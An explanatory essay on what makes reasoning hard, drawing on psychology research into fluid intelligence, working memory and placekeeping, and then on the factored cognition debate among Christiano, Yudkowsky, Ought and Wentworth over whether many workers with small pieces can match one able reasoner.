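Duncan's idea also draws on goal neglect. *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* describes this as a failure in which people can state a rule but make no attempt to follow it. To detect it in patients with frontal lobe damage, researchers devised a task in which number-letter pairs appear in quick succession. They then found the same failure among ordinary people.

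In a later experiment, two groups did the same task, noticing whether items matched in colour, shape or both. The only difference was that one group had received a more complex set of rules beforehand. People in that group were much more likely to neglect a rule, commonly by treating a match in both colour and shape as a match in only one. They could often still state the correct rule when the researchers asked them afterwards. This kind of neglect correlated strongly with low fluid intelligence, and Bhandari and Duncan (2014) also describe the two as closely related.

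In Duncan's explanation, as summarized in *Inattention and task switching performance*, a person preparing for a new task builds a mental model of it from the relevant facts and instructions. As the instructions grow more complex, more components compete for a place in the model, and some people have too little capacity for all of them. A rule left out of the model may stay in memory without affecting what the person does.

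*Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* (Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan, 2017) complicates the claim that splitting a problem removes its difficulty. The researchers gave people a task with several independent rules, but people had to apply only one rule at a time, so the task was already split into successive parts. People with lower fluid intelligence still did worse when the task had more rules.

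Both this task and the separated grids have independent parts, but they differ in how much the person has to organise. Someone looking at three separate grids can see the whole plan on the page and only has to work through it, whereas someone with a list of rules has to keep them all in mind and recall the right one at the right moment. A split seems to help weaker solvers most when it also relieves them of managing the parts. This supports the idea of chaining short tasks together, because a worker who has been told only one rule can't confuse it with others. But somebody still has to choose the right rule for that worker and pass it on at the right time.

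### How far the result reaches

*A core cognitive operation in problem solving and intelligence* (2021), from Duncan's group at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, describes the problems in the 2017 study as "trivially easy" once they are split in advance. It concludes from the study that standard tests of fluid intelligence measure the ability to organise a problem into separate, easily solved parts. The unit was a little more cautious in its 2017 summary, where it suggested that the tests "primarily" measure this ability.

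The main difficulty with the bold version is that the researchers designed the problems to be separable. They attached three shapes to a circle and gave each shape its own rule, so they knew in advance that a clean split existed. The study is strong evidence that when such a split exists, weaker solvers struggle mostly with finding it and sticking to it. It can't show how often a clean split exists, in IQ tests or elsewhere.

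Duncan can reply that real tests contain many problems of this kind. One is the diamond problem from Raven's test, whose rules for shape, shading and direction are independent of each other. He can also cite the strong correlation between his test and the Culture Fair. This is reasonable evidence that the two tests measure much the same thing, but not proof, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on almost any other. We can also learn little from it about problems that go beyond those on IQ tests.

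Each part was also very easy. Once a person had isolated a shape, they only had to notice a simple relation, such as "it stays the same". Chuderski argues that fluid intelligence is largely the ability to represent the key relation in a task, which requires binding each object to the right role in that relation. On this account, low scorers may do badly on combined problems because they have to keep three sets of bindings apart, and do well on separated problems because they need only one set at a time. Duncan's results fit this account about as well as they fit his own.

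An experiment could tell the two accounts apart by using separate grids with unusual rules. If people with low fluid intelligence did nearly as well as everyone else, their difficulty would be in splitting the problem. If they fell far behind, as seems more likely for rules as strange as those in ARC, the main difficulty would lie inside one of the pieces, and splitting the problem for them would only help them keep track of the parts. Duncan's view has also moved somewhat in this direction. *Integrated intelligence from distributed brain activity* (Duncan, Assem and Shashidhara, 2020) describes the core process as both "focus and integration", which organises the components of a mental operation into the structure it requires, so the solver has to put the right parts back together as well as separate them.

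A third objection is that the separated layout may simply be easier on working memory. O'Brien and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out, although they tried to keep memory demands low in both layouts. Someone solving a combined problem has to remember which of the three shapes they are working on as they look from cell to cell, and which ones they have already drawn. With separate grids, they can see both at a glance.

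Duncan's group has a partial answer. A person who can draw one shape at a time, with no time limit and the whole problem in view, has very little to store, yet low scorers still did badly on the combined problems. Most of them could probably remember a single shape. The group also has evidence that the usual memory tests miss the kind of memory that matters most here. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (Duncan, Schramm and colleagues, 2012) found that the ability to use new task rules correlated more strongly with fluid intelligence than several traditional memory tests did, including tests of how many items a person can hold and a test of visual short-term memory. It describes the load on this ability as depending on the total complexity of the instructions, not on how much a person has to do at any one moment.

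This answer works well against the idea that low scorers just have a smaller store for shapes or digits, but less well against the idea that memory matters at all, since keeping a set of rules organised and ready for use is itself a kind of working memory. Duncan would say that this organising is segmentation. Others could say that people segment badly because they can't hold the plan in memory. The experiments with two layouts change segmentation and memory demands together, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that measuring how much each contributes by itself will take further work.

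## Can an IQ score be explained by performance on second-long tasks?

Splitting a matrix problem into small steps in advance greatly helps weaker solvers, but they still have to do the steps, and some people may do them faster or more reliably than others. If these differences added up to differences in IQ, an IQ score would be little more than the sum of a person's performance on very short tasks. Psychologists have pursued versions of this idea since Francis Galton measured reaction times on a large scale in the late nineteenth century. They have found short tasks that predict IQ, but only modestly, and part of the prediction seems to come from attention. Reasoning also depends heavily on what a person can keep in mind from one step to the next.

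### Pressing buttons and comparing lines

In a test of simple reaction time, a person rests a finger on a button and presses it as soon as a zero appears on a screen. In the four-choice version, they rest two fingers of each hand on buttons numbered 1 to 4 and press the one that matches the digit on the screen. *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* (Der and Deary, 2017) analysed the results of 2,196 people from the Glasgow area, aged about 30, 50 or 69. On average, the 30-year-olds took 0.29 seconds in the simple version and 0.54 seconds in the four-choice version, while the 69-year-olds took 0.35 and 0.73 seconds.

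The same people answered part of the Alice Heim 4, a test of general intelligence with questions on arithmetic, vocabulary and analogies. Depending on the age group, their scores had correlations of −0.27 to −0.32 with simple reaction time and −0.44 to −0.53 with four-choice reaction time. The correlations are negative because people with higher scores tend to respond faster. Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants. According to Der and Deary, the correlations with g in that review ranged from −0.22 for simple reaction time to −0.40 for eight-choice reaction time.

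The other well-known task measures inspection time, which is how briefly a person can see something and still judge it correctly. Eisma and de Winter (2020) describe the standard version in *How Do People Perform an Inspection Time Task?*. Two vertical lines, one plainly longer than the other, appear with a bar across the top. A fraction of a second later, a pattern covers them, and the person says which line was longer. They can take as long as they like to answer, so responding quickly doesn't help. Their inspection time is the shortest exposure at which they are still right, say, 90 percent of the time. Eisma and de Winter cite a meta-analysis of 92 studies by Grudnik and Kranzler, who estimated the correlation between inspection time and IQ at −0.30, or −0.51 after correcting for imperfect measurement and for samples in which people's abilities varied too little.

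Squaring a correlation gives the shared variance, the proportion of variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. Simple reaction time shares about 5 percent of its variance with g by the review's figure, and eight-choice reaction time shares 16 percent. Inspection time shares 9 percent with IQ, or 26 percent after the correction. The highest figure in Der and Deary's data is 28 percent, for 69-year-olds on the four-choice task.

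Because inspection time explains only 9 percent of the variance in IQ, knowing someone's inspection time narrows down their IQ very little. People whose inspection time is one standard deviation better than average have an expected IQ of 104.5, but their actual IQs have a standard deviation of about 14 points, compared with 15 in the whole population. Even with the corrected correlation, the expected IQ would be only about 108 and the standard deviation about 13 points.

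Der and Deary's higher correlations come from a sample that represents the local population well, which is a strong reason to take them seriously. However, their intelligence test allowed ten minutes for 65 questions, or about nine seconds a question, so quick people may have scored higher partly because they reached more questions.

Researchers have also tried to isolate a single mental step by subtraction. Reaction times get longer as the number of choices grows, and the extra time per choice should reflect the decision itself, without the time it takes to see the digit and move a finger. Researchers first hypothesized that only this extra time would correlate with IQ. Der and Deary report that later work found plain reaction times predict test scores better than this extra time does. Similarly, the speed of Sternberg's individual components often had little to do with how well people reasoned.

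### Speed or attention?

According to the strongest version of the mental speed theory, people are more intelligent because they carry out simple mental operations faster. Inspection time has been the best evidence for this, because the task seems to involve little besides mental speed. In 1976, Ted Nettelbeck and a colleague reported correlations with IQ of about −0.9. Later researchers attributed such high figures to small samples with an artificially wide range of ability. By 2001, Nettelbeck had concluded in *Correlation between inspection time and psychometric abilities* that the evidence no longer supported the claim that inspection time measures the speed of a single mechanism.

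The task also involves more than speed. Eisma and de Winter tested 147 engineering students and found that those who blinked while the lines were visible did worse. They gave 159 new students better instructions and some practice, and accuracy improved substantially. In this group, accuracy correlated at only 0.18 with scores on a short Raven's test, though engineering students probably differ less in reasoning ability than people in general, which would lower the correlation.

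Tsukahara, Mashburn and colleagues (2025), in *Faster, Smarter, and More Attentive*, argue that people who control their attention well are better at both judging the lines and reasoning. They gave people a large set of tests and found that attention control statistically explained the correlation between inspection time and fluid intelligence. They also describe an earlier experiment in which 25 people judged the lines while concentrating on an unrelated listening task. People with *higher* intelligence did worse on the lines, presumably because they concentrated better on the listening task.

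This kind of statistical explanation can't show which ability causes the other, since people who take in information quickly may find it easier to stay focused. But it weakens the idea that inspection time measures a basic component of reasoning. The task may predict IQ scores because both it and IQ tests require concentration.

### A person's slowest responses

Larson and Alderton found in 1990 that people's slowest responses predicted their intelligence best, a pattern psychologists call the worst performance rule. To test for it, researchers sort each person's reaction times from fastest to slowest, divide them into, say, five equal groups, and correlate each group with intelligence. Larson and Alderton used a similar method. If IQ depended on how fast a person's mind can work, the fastest responses should have predicted it best.

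*A meta-analysis of the worst performance rule* (Schubert, 2019) combined 23 datasets with 3,767 people. Cognitive ability correlated at −0.18 with people's fastest response times, −0.28 with their average ones and −0.33 with their slowest, which is about 3, 8 and 11 percent of shared variance. The slowest times predicted ability only slightly better than the average ones, and the margins of error overlapped widely, so Schubert proposed renaming the worst performance rule the "not-best performance" rule.

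The most popular explanation is that people with lower ability have more or longer lapses of attention. *A Differential–Developmental Model (DDM)* explains why these lapses would hardly affect their fastest responses. They can respond as quickly as anyone else when they are paying attention as the signal appears, but they respond very late when their mind has wandered.

In *Do Attentional Lapses Account for the Worst Performance Rule?* (2021), Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues tested this explanation with 85 people. Participants judged whether a digit was more or less than five, or whether it was odd or even, depending on its colour. Every few trials, they reported whether their thoughts were on the task. The researchers also recorded brain activity and had people tap along to a metronome, since uneven tapping is a sign of wandering attention. Together, these measures of lapses accounted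 for the worst performance rule, though most had small effects individually. The researchers found the same in a much larger dataset.

*The Worst Performance Rule, or the Not-Best Performance Rule?* (Welhaf, Smeekens and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed a study of more than 500 students, with more mixed results. How often students' minds wandered was related mostly to their slowest response times. But working memory correlated about equally with average and slowest response times, so rare lapses can't be the only reason reaction times predict ability.

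Der and Deary's results also count somewhat against lapses as an explanation. Lapses should make a person's reaction times vary more, but this variation had almost no relation to intelligence once Der and Deary adjusted for each person's average. However, each person did only 20 simple and 40 four-choice trials, which may be too few to catch rare lapses. Lapses also raise the average, so adjusting for it removes part of their effect.

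Even small differences in reliability could matter greatly over a long problem. Carpenter and colleagues printed the record of one student, who looked at a cell or an option 60 times while solving a single matrix problem. Suppose that every look has to go well. Someone who lapses on one look in 200 would get through all 60 without a lapse about 74 percent of the time, and someone who lapses on one in 50 about 30 percent of the time. Real solvers can look again, so the gap is probably much smaller. But to recover from a lapse, they have to remember what they were doing and what they had already worked out.

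### What a person carries between steps

*Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?* (Kyllonen and Christal, 1990) estimated the correlation between reasoning and working memory at 0.80 to 0.90, or 64 to 81 percent of shared variance, in four studies with 723, 412, 415 and 594 people. These correlations are between factors, which are estimates of what several tests have in common without the measurement error in each. The shared variance should therefore be compared with the corrected figure for inspection time, which is much lower at 26 percent.

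A typical working-memory test requires people to remember something while they work on something else. They might alternate between checking an equation and seeing a letter, then recall all the letters in order. Each step is easy and takes a few seconds at most, but it is hard to keep the letters in mind while checking the equations.

People with more working memory can hold more rules and partial answers at once, which could explain part of the high correlation. Carpenter and colleagues' program BETTERAVEN solved fewer problems when it had less memory. But if capacity were the whole explanation, working memory should matter more on problems with more rules. Most studies that have looked for this pattern in people's answers to Raven's problems have not found it. The link is about as strong on problems with one rule as on problems with four.

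*Which Working Memory Functions Predict Intelligence* (Oberauer, Süß and colleagues, 2008) addresses a narrower question than how much a person can store. Tsukahara and colleagues note that Oberauer has pointed to the ability to update the contents of working memory and to bind items together in it. In a matrix problem, binding means remembering that the star belongs on the left of the bottom row, not just that there was a star. Randall Engle, who co-wrote *Faster, Smarter, and More Attentive*, gives the main role to the control of attention.

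Another possibility is that people lose track of where they are. Placekeeping is the ability to carry out steps in a set order without skipping or repeating any. Burgoyne, Hambrick and Altmann (2019), in *Placekeeping Ability as a Component of Fluid Intelligence*, gave two tests of it to students at Michigan State University. In one, the letters of UNRAVEL stand for seven simple questions about the characters on a screen, each with two possible answers. The student answers one question per screen, in the order of the letters. All seven questions can be answered from any screen, so the student has to remember which one comes next. Every so often, the student has to stop and type strings of random letters before picking up where they left off. In the other test, students put three neighbouring letters on a wheel into alphabetical order, then move one place clockwise and do the same, with similar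 interruptions.

An error on these tests means doing the wrong step, whether or not the student gets the answer right. On average, students did the wrong step about 10 percent of the time on UNRAVEL and 13 percent on the wheel, but some never did and others did more than half the time. The students had been given the steps and their order, and each step was easy.

The researchers recruited 283 students and analysed data from 248, excluding those who kept their place no better than chance and a few with extreme scores. They measured fluid intelligence with half of the Raven's problems and a test of letter patterns. Working memory alone accounted for 7.6 percent of the variance in fluid intelligence, and placekeeping added 11.9 percent. When they entered placekeeping into the analysis first, it accounted for 17.5 percent and working memory added only 2 percent.

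In a further analysis that removes measurement error, working memory and placekeeping together accounted for 77.1 percent of the variance in fluid intelligence, and only placekeeping made a significant contribution of its own. This result is less impressive than it sounds because fluid intelligence here means whatever the two reasoning tests had in common, and they correlated at only 0.26. One of the two working-memory tests also had almost no correlation with either reasoning test, which is unusual. Without that test, placekeeping still added more than working memory did, but the gap was smaller (9.5 percent against 5 percent).

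Burgoyne and colleagues also counted speed as part of placekeeping, and speed contributed about as much to the prediction as accuracy did. The average step took 3.7 seconds on UNRAVEL and 4.9 seconds on the wheel. The students took no separate reaction-time test, so some of the result may reflect general quickness. Errors are better evidence than speed that people differ in what happens between steps.

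Ticking off each step on a checklist would remove nearly all the difficulty of UNRAVEL, but would help much less with an unfamiliar matrix problem, where the solver has to find the steps first.

### How g could come from many small parts

A single ability underlying all mental tests would explain g, but the early twentieth-century British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the tests could correlate without one. In his sampling theory, the mind has very many small elements, each test draws on many of them, and two tests correlate because they happen to draw on some of the same ones.

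Suppose there are 10,000 equally important elements, and strength in one doesn't predict strength in another. One test uses a random 49 percent of them, or 4,900, and another uses a random 64 percent, or 6,400. On average, the tests will share 0.49 × 0.64 × 10,000 = 3,136 elements. If a score is the sum of its elements, its variance is proportional to the number of elements, and the covariance of two scores (how far they vary together) is proportional to the number they share. The expected correlation is therefore about 3,136 / √(4,900 × 6,400) = 0.56. For any fractions p and q, it is about √(pq).

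A single general ability would give the same result. If one test correlated with g at 0.7 and the other at 0.8, and they had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The values 0.7 and 0.8 are the square roots of Thomson's two fractions, and the match holds for any number of tests. A table of correlations therefore can't show by itself whether one thing or thousands produced it.

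In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities are separate at first and help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary understands more of a mathematics lesson, and practice with mathematics may in turn help them follow a complicated argument. In a simplified version with two abilities, each ends up at its own natural limit plus 0.3 times the level of the other. If the natural limits are unrelated and vary equally from child to child, the adult abilities will correlate at 2 × 0.3 / (1 + 0.3²), or about 0.55. This is nearly the same correlation as in Thomson's example, although the two abilities share no elements and no general ability lies behind them.

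Kovacs and Conway published process overlap theory in 2016. As Welhaf and colleagues describe it, every task requires many processes specific to its own domain, such as language or spatial thinking, and some general executive processes, such as blocking out distractions. The parts that tasks share are therefore not a random sample. Within a domain, strength in one process can make up for weakness in another. But strong spatial processes can't make up for weak executive ones, so the executive processes act as a bottleneck. A person who can rotate a figure in their head may still fail a problem because they forgot why they were rotating it.

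Defenders of a single ability can reply that these theories show only that g *could* have many causes. They can also point to how well simple tasks predict performance on very different ones. Among Der and Deary's 50-year-olds, scores on a four-choice reaction test correlated at 0.47 with scores on an intelligence test. If the intelligence test drew on 64 percent of Thomson's elements, the reaction test would have to draw on about 35 percent of them. Pressing one of four buttons seems unlikely to require that many. A mental speed theory can explain the correlation more easily, since a faster mind would do everything faster.

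Thomson's supporters could answer that a few elements, such as staying alert, are needed for nearly every task. But they would then be giving up random sampling and coming close to process overlap theory. A defender of g might reply that a process needed for nearly every task is a general ability. The remaining disagreement is whether there is one such process or several. Welhaf and colleagues' results fit the idea of several processes somewhat better, because mind-wandering and working memory were related to reaction times in different ways. This is limited evidence, though, since two imperfect measures of one ability could also relate differently to reaction times.

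### Parts of an ability and parts of a task

Even if Thomson was right that g is made of thousands of small elements, a reasoning problem might not be divisible into thousands of subtasks. His elements don't each take a question and return an answer, as a subtask does, and a person may need hundreds of them at once to see that two figures match. Conversely, a single general ability might determine how fast each person adds numbers, but 200 people could still divide a list of 200 sums among themselves.

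The correlations can't settle the question either, because g describes differences between people (or between AI models, in studies that look for a common factor in their scores). A step that everyone does equally well contributes nothing to those differences, even if nobody can solve the problem without it. For example, almost every adult can see that a star should follow a star, so this step would hardly correlate with IQ, even on problems that require it. For the same reason, the 9 percent of variance that inspection time shares with IQ does not mean that quick judgments make up 9 percent of reasoning.

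The studies of memory and placekeeping suggest which kinds of help would let people share a problem. If weaker solvers mostly lose their place, a coordinator with a list can keep track of it for them. If they mostly struggle to link pieces of information, dividing the problem among several people may make it harder, because the person who knows that the missing shape is a star may not know where it goes.

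## Could many people, each given a short piece, reason as well as one able person?

The theory of computing suggests that they could. In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time, according to a table of rules. Under one rule, for example, a machine in state 5 that reads a 1 writes a 0, moves one square left and goes into state 8. With the right table and enough tape, such a machine can carry out any computation that a modern computer can. Each step is so simple that a clerk could look up one rule, follow it and hand the tape to the next clerk. If human reasoning is a kind of computation, a long enough line of clerks could carry it out.

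Ought (2018), a research organisation that studied how to divide up reasoning, reports in a progress update that its engineer Derek Elkins checked part of this argument in practice. He used the lambda calculus, a minimal notation that can express any computation. His program asked a person how to take each small step in evaluating an expression, and stored the answers. After two short expressions, it had stored enough answers to evaluate every later expression without asking anyone.

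However, somebody still has to write an expression worth working out. Clerks who had never seen a matrix problem could run BETTERAVEN, the stronger of Carpenter and colleagues' two programs, by applying its instructions to slips of paper, and they would solve as many Raven's problems as the program did. But Carpenter and colleagues wrote the instructions. The clerks would fail the same two problems as the program, and none of them could add the rules it lacked.

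The argument also puts no limit on the number of steps. Suppose a program for human reasoning needed a trillion simple steps to match one second of thought. One clerk doing one step per second would need about 32,000 years. A million clerks would need nearly 12 days if they could share the steps perfectly. To match the 23 seconds that Carpenter's student spent looking at one problem, they would need about nine months. The real number of steps could be far higher or lower, since nobody has written the program.

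Someone with no insight into a problem can still write a program to solve it, but the program will take more steps. For example, the clerks could try every rule that can be written down, starting with the shortest. A notation with 20 symbols has about 10 trillion strings of ten symbols, and each further symbol multiplies that number by 20. A better program needs fewer steps because its author already knows something about where to look.

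### Workers who split the problem themselves

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a scheme called capability amplification, in which the workers understand their own piece of the problem and decide how to divide it. The workers are weak but trustworthy agents who work together on problems that none of them could solve alone. Developers then train an AI system to imitate the whole group, make a new group out of copies of that system, and repeat the process. Christiano hoped this would produce very capable systems that remained safe. The scheme can work only if groups can keep solving harder problems by dividing them up.

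Factored cognition is reasoning done by many workers who each see only a small and mostly independent part of the problem. Ought's *Factored Cognition* illustrates it with a thought experiment. With 15 minutes and a computer, you could look up a fact or do a calculation, but you probably couldn't learn enough about an unfamiliar field of physics to answer a hard question about it. In the thought experiment, you can also delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who have 15 minutes each but work so fast that you see their answers immediately. Each copy has 100 assistants of its own, and so on.

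The total thinking time grows a hundredfold with each level. The first hundred assistants have 25 hours between them, the next level has 2,500 hours, and the level below that has 250,000, or about 125 years of full-time work. But the person at the top still has only 15 minutes. If they use all hundred assistants, they have nine seconds to write each question and read the answer.

The scheme as it stands also can't work with one-second tasks, because nobody can read a problem, think of a useful subquestion and write it down in a second. Either some workers need more time to divide the problem, or everyone has to follow a procedure that somebody fixed in advance, as Turing's clerks do.

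### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suspected that even workers with a whole day each would end up as clerks. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he recalls Christiano telling him that people in the scheme would live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other workers, and that nobody would have any idea of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

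The name comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who speaks only English sits in a room with instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the instructions and passes out fluent answers without understanding a word. Searle used the example to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. Yudkowsky thinks that the room as a whole can understand Chinese, but that this doesn't help the person inside, who would have no say in the dish if the room ordered food.

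Yudkowsky worried mainly about safety, since the workers' good intentions may have no effect on a system that none of them understands. But he also doubted that the system would be very intelligent. As he understood the scheme, it would start with workers less able than the average person, and he was not sure that any number of workers with an IQ of 90, living for one day each, would ever invent fire or the wheel. Such workers would be fairly ordinary apart from their short lives. Yudkowsky's doubt is an intuition about an extreme case, and he offers no evidence for it.

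His more precise example was Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks. Training adjusts the numbers in a network to reduce its errors. Second derivatives, which measure how the slope of the error changes as the numbers change, help with this. A network with a million adjustable numbers has a trillion second derivatives, and the full table of them is called the Hessian. The method gets much of the benefit of the table without writing it out. Yudkowsky imagined workers who start their one day knowing only arithmetic and are smart enough to learn algebra by the end of it. He asked how they could invent this method without just operating a Turing machine that runs a much smarter program. If they did operate one, he wrote, each worker would be like an immortal dog trained to run the machine.

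He chose the example because he thought it had no everyday metaphor. A worker might grasp second derivatives by thinking of acceleration, but an engineer needs more than a metaphor to design with Hessian-free optimization. Even if a good metaphor existed, someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

Christiano replied that the obvious way to convince Yudkowsky was to "actually run the experiment". Inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time, but he expected to manage tasks that looked even harder to him. He agreed that a group could run a dangerous process that its members did not understand, and that this would mean the scheme had failed. He thought they disagreed about "the decomposability of cognitive work". He hoped to find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed, and then test them.

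In the comments on the exchange, Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists, working one after another for a week each, could match one scientist working for a year. A sceptical commenter thought they probably could. But he did not believe that ten million scientists with ten minutes each, about 190 years in total, could match one scientist with a week, unless they acted as "human transistors". He argued that a scientist with a week can spend a day or two learning what others have found and still have time to add to it, whereas a scientist with ten minutes never catches up. If he is right, a piece of thinking has a minimum useful length, which depends on how much a worker has to know before they can contribute. For a small matrix problem, this might be only a few seconds.

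Christiano answered that no single worker has to hold all of the knowledge, because different people could each keep track of a different condition that a theory has to satisfy. He claimed that people can divide anything they can state formally, including calculus, because intuition only reaches the same results faster than formal steps would. This is plausible for checking a calculation, but it doesn't explain how the first person to invent calculus knew which formal steps to write down.

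He also conceded that some skills may exist only in the trained brain of the person who has them. A group can't extract such a skill by asking that person short questions, and would have to learn it from scratch. This matters for matrix problems because a strong solver may see a useful grouping without being able to explain how.

### Ought's experiments

In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with Mosaic, a program in which people split a question into a tree of subquestions. Each session had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In six of the sessions, they worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. They generally had 90 seconds at a time to answer a question or divide it further.

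One person could answer such a question in five to ten minutes, but the group needed at least one to two hours. Most sessions therefore ended before the participants finished, and they solved only a few of the questions. Ought was confident the participants could learn to solve them reliably with more time and practice, but thought the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of factored cognition.

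The organisers had expected a human manager to hand out the work, but this proved too difficult, so they wrote software to do it. Keeping a group's work in order is apparently demanding in itself, as keeping their place in a simple sequence was for Burgoyne and colleagues' students. The time limit also made people frantic. Ought came to prefer limits on how much a worker could read and write, such as 400 characters. These limits test whether people can work with little context, but no longer whether they can work in short bursts.

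In the organisation's other experiment, Relay, people worked in a chain instead of a tree. Each player worked for ten minutes on a programming problem from the website Project Euler, then left their notes and code for the next player. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Players could see the whole problem and everything earlier players had left.

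Ninety-eight people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, but solved only four. Each problem got about seven attempts on average, or 70 minutes of work. A single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for most of them, so the relay could have failed on many problems even if nothing had been lost in the handovers. This makes the result weaker evidence against decomposition than it seems.

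In some chains, the document grew so long that a new player spent most of their ten minutes reading. Players did better when someone had left them a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest chain had 41 players, who made substantial progress but never found a bug that was confined to one line of code. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, which was hard to do in ten minutes.

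The first two experiments let participants find their own decomposition, but the third, which Ought (2020) describes in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, gave them one. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built the best case for the claim, with several subclaims and a few short quotations to support each. A second expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step's conclusion was to be true. Some judged a subclaim from its quotations, and others judged the main claim on the assumption that the subclaims were true. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

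The researchers analysed 49 claims, of which 24 were true. Judges who saw a claim without evidence did no better than chance, so they couldn't have been relying on what they already knew. With the full arguments, the method accepted 11 claims, and 10 of these were true. But it rejected the other 14 true claims. Its overall accuracy was 69 percent, compared with 51 percent for rejecting every claim.

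Even this modest success is uncertain, because Ought chose the best rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data. Under another reasonable rule, only about 60 percent of the accepted claims were true. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Ought also found no clear evidence that splitting arguments into subclaims worked better than going straight from quotations to the main claim.

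The mistakes show how a piece can mislead someone who sees nothing else. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". A judge who saw only these would reasonably picture teenagers. But the reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from details elsewhere in the review, such as a character who had graduated from college. No short quotation could correct the impression, because the evidence was spread over the whole review.

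True claims had the same problem. A reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film experimental without calling it that. Each sentence is weak evidence by itself, so a judge who saw only one or two could reasonably doubt the claim. In other cases, the argument was missing a necessary step, and judges did not notice. The second expert could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations and there was nothing to quote.

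Ought proposed larger trees, simpler steps and rebuttals in the experts' own words. These changes might well have prevented some of these errors. But the study tested only whether isolated people can *check* a decomposition made by experts who had read the whole review.

A success in a trial of this kind would be much more informative than a failure, because it would show that isolated workers can divide a hard problem and solve it, while a failure may be due to a lack of practice, poor software or too few people. Three levels of Ought's thought experiment would require more than a million workers, which is more than any trial could recruit. The 2018 sessions drew on people from AI research organisations, so even a complete success would not have answered Yudkowsky's question about workers with an IQ of 90.

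Christiano predicted in 2018 that good demonstrations would arrive within one or two years. He expected people to learn to break up tasks such as designing Hessian-free optimization without each acting like a transistor, although for the hardest tasks ordinary people would have to stand in for some of the pieces. Two years later, he told a reader who asked that the demonstrations had not arrived and that progress was much slower than he had hoped. Ought later turned to giving subquestions to language models.

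### The evidence from institutions

Lack of practice is a weaker excuse for companies and governments, which have divided up work for centuries. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, bases his case against problem factorization largely on them. He accepts that assembly lines and competitive markets divide some problems very well. But a general scheme like Christiano's has to divide every problem it is given, and then every subproblem, so one that people can't divide may be enough to stop it.

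According to Wentworth, large bureaucracies work badly even though most people in them are decent and trying to help. He thinks the tree itself causes some of the trouble. A worker far down might ignore their question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, others will pass it upward whether or not it is true. A large enough tree will produce many such messages, and the most persuasive will tend to reach the top. When the final answer is wrong, it is also hard to tell which piece of work caused the error, as the 41 players found.

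Critics reply that real organisations have problems largely because their members want different things. An employee may exaggerate their contribution or hide a mistake, whereas copies of one person with a shared goal would have less reason to. Copies could also learn one careful procedure and use it everywhere, while a company has to train each new employee. Finally, a very large tree could devote most of its workers to coordination, which no company could afford.

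Wentworth answers that he has seen serious coordination problems in startups of about 20 people who had little interest in claiming credit. He also notes that people who share a goal still have to find out what others know and how much a request would burden them. And since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, he sees no reason to expect an enormous one to be better.

His critics have a good point about copies, but it hardly applies to ordinary people, who differ from each other and must each learn the procedure. On the other hand, nobody working on a matrix problem has much to gain from a wrong answer, and the problem is far smaller than anything a government handles. Institutions therefore provide only indirect evidence about abstract reasoning. An engineer with long experience of design teams made the most relevant observation in this debate. He wrote that ten people can design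 a better device than any one of them, but only because they constantly explain things to each other until their understanding largely overlaps. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail, he argued. For example, the easiest way to solve a laser problem may be to change the software, but nobody would notice this if each person knew only about lasers or only about software.

### Dividing a problem while solving it

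One able person also has to think one thought at a time. Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, argues that ordinary thought already works through subproblems. Most people can't see the answer to 12 times 17 at once, so they start with an easier problem, 10 times 17, to get 170, then work out 2 times 17 to get 34, and add the two to make 204. In Harth's account, the clever part is that the mind responds to a question it can't answer by producing another question. He thinks people do much the same when they choose a present for a friend and ask themselves what her hobbies are.

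If this is right, a person who thinks for a long time and a tree of workers both use factored cognition, and we still need to explain why the person might do better. Harth's main explanation is that good subquestions come from the answers to earlier ones. A person can alternate between asking and answering thousands of times, but a worker in a tree soon runs out of time, even if their assistants answer every question perfectly.

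He describes this with a simple model, in which each answer adds a fixed fraction *c* to the progress made so far. After *t* questions, progress has grown by a factor of (1 + *c*)ᵗ. Suppose a worker in a tree has time for 20 questions, and each answer adds 10 percent because assistants have put a lot of work into it. The worker's progress grows nearly sevenfold. A person working alone might gain only 2 percent from each quick answer, but after 200 questions their progress would grow more than fiftyfold. After only 60 questions, it would grow about threefold, less than that of the worker in the tree. The model explains how a person working alone could make more progress, but it doesn't show that they usually would, because nobody has measured *c* for real problems.

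Harth's other explanation is that workers have to put everything they pass on into words. A worker may discover something that matters more to the whole problem than the answer to their own question, but leave it out because they don't know what the whole problem is. In Carpenter's misleading problem, for example, the worker assigned the rectangles would report "no rule found". The person at the top would need similar reports about the curves and the lines, and would then have to come up with a new idea.

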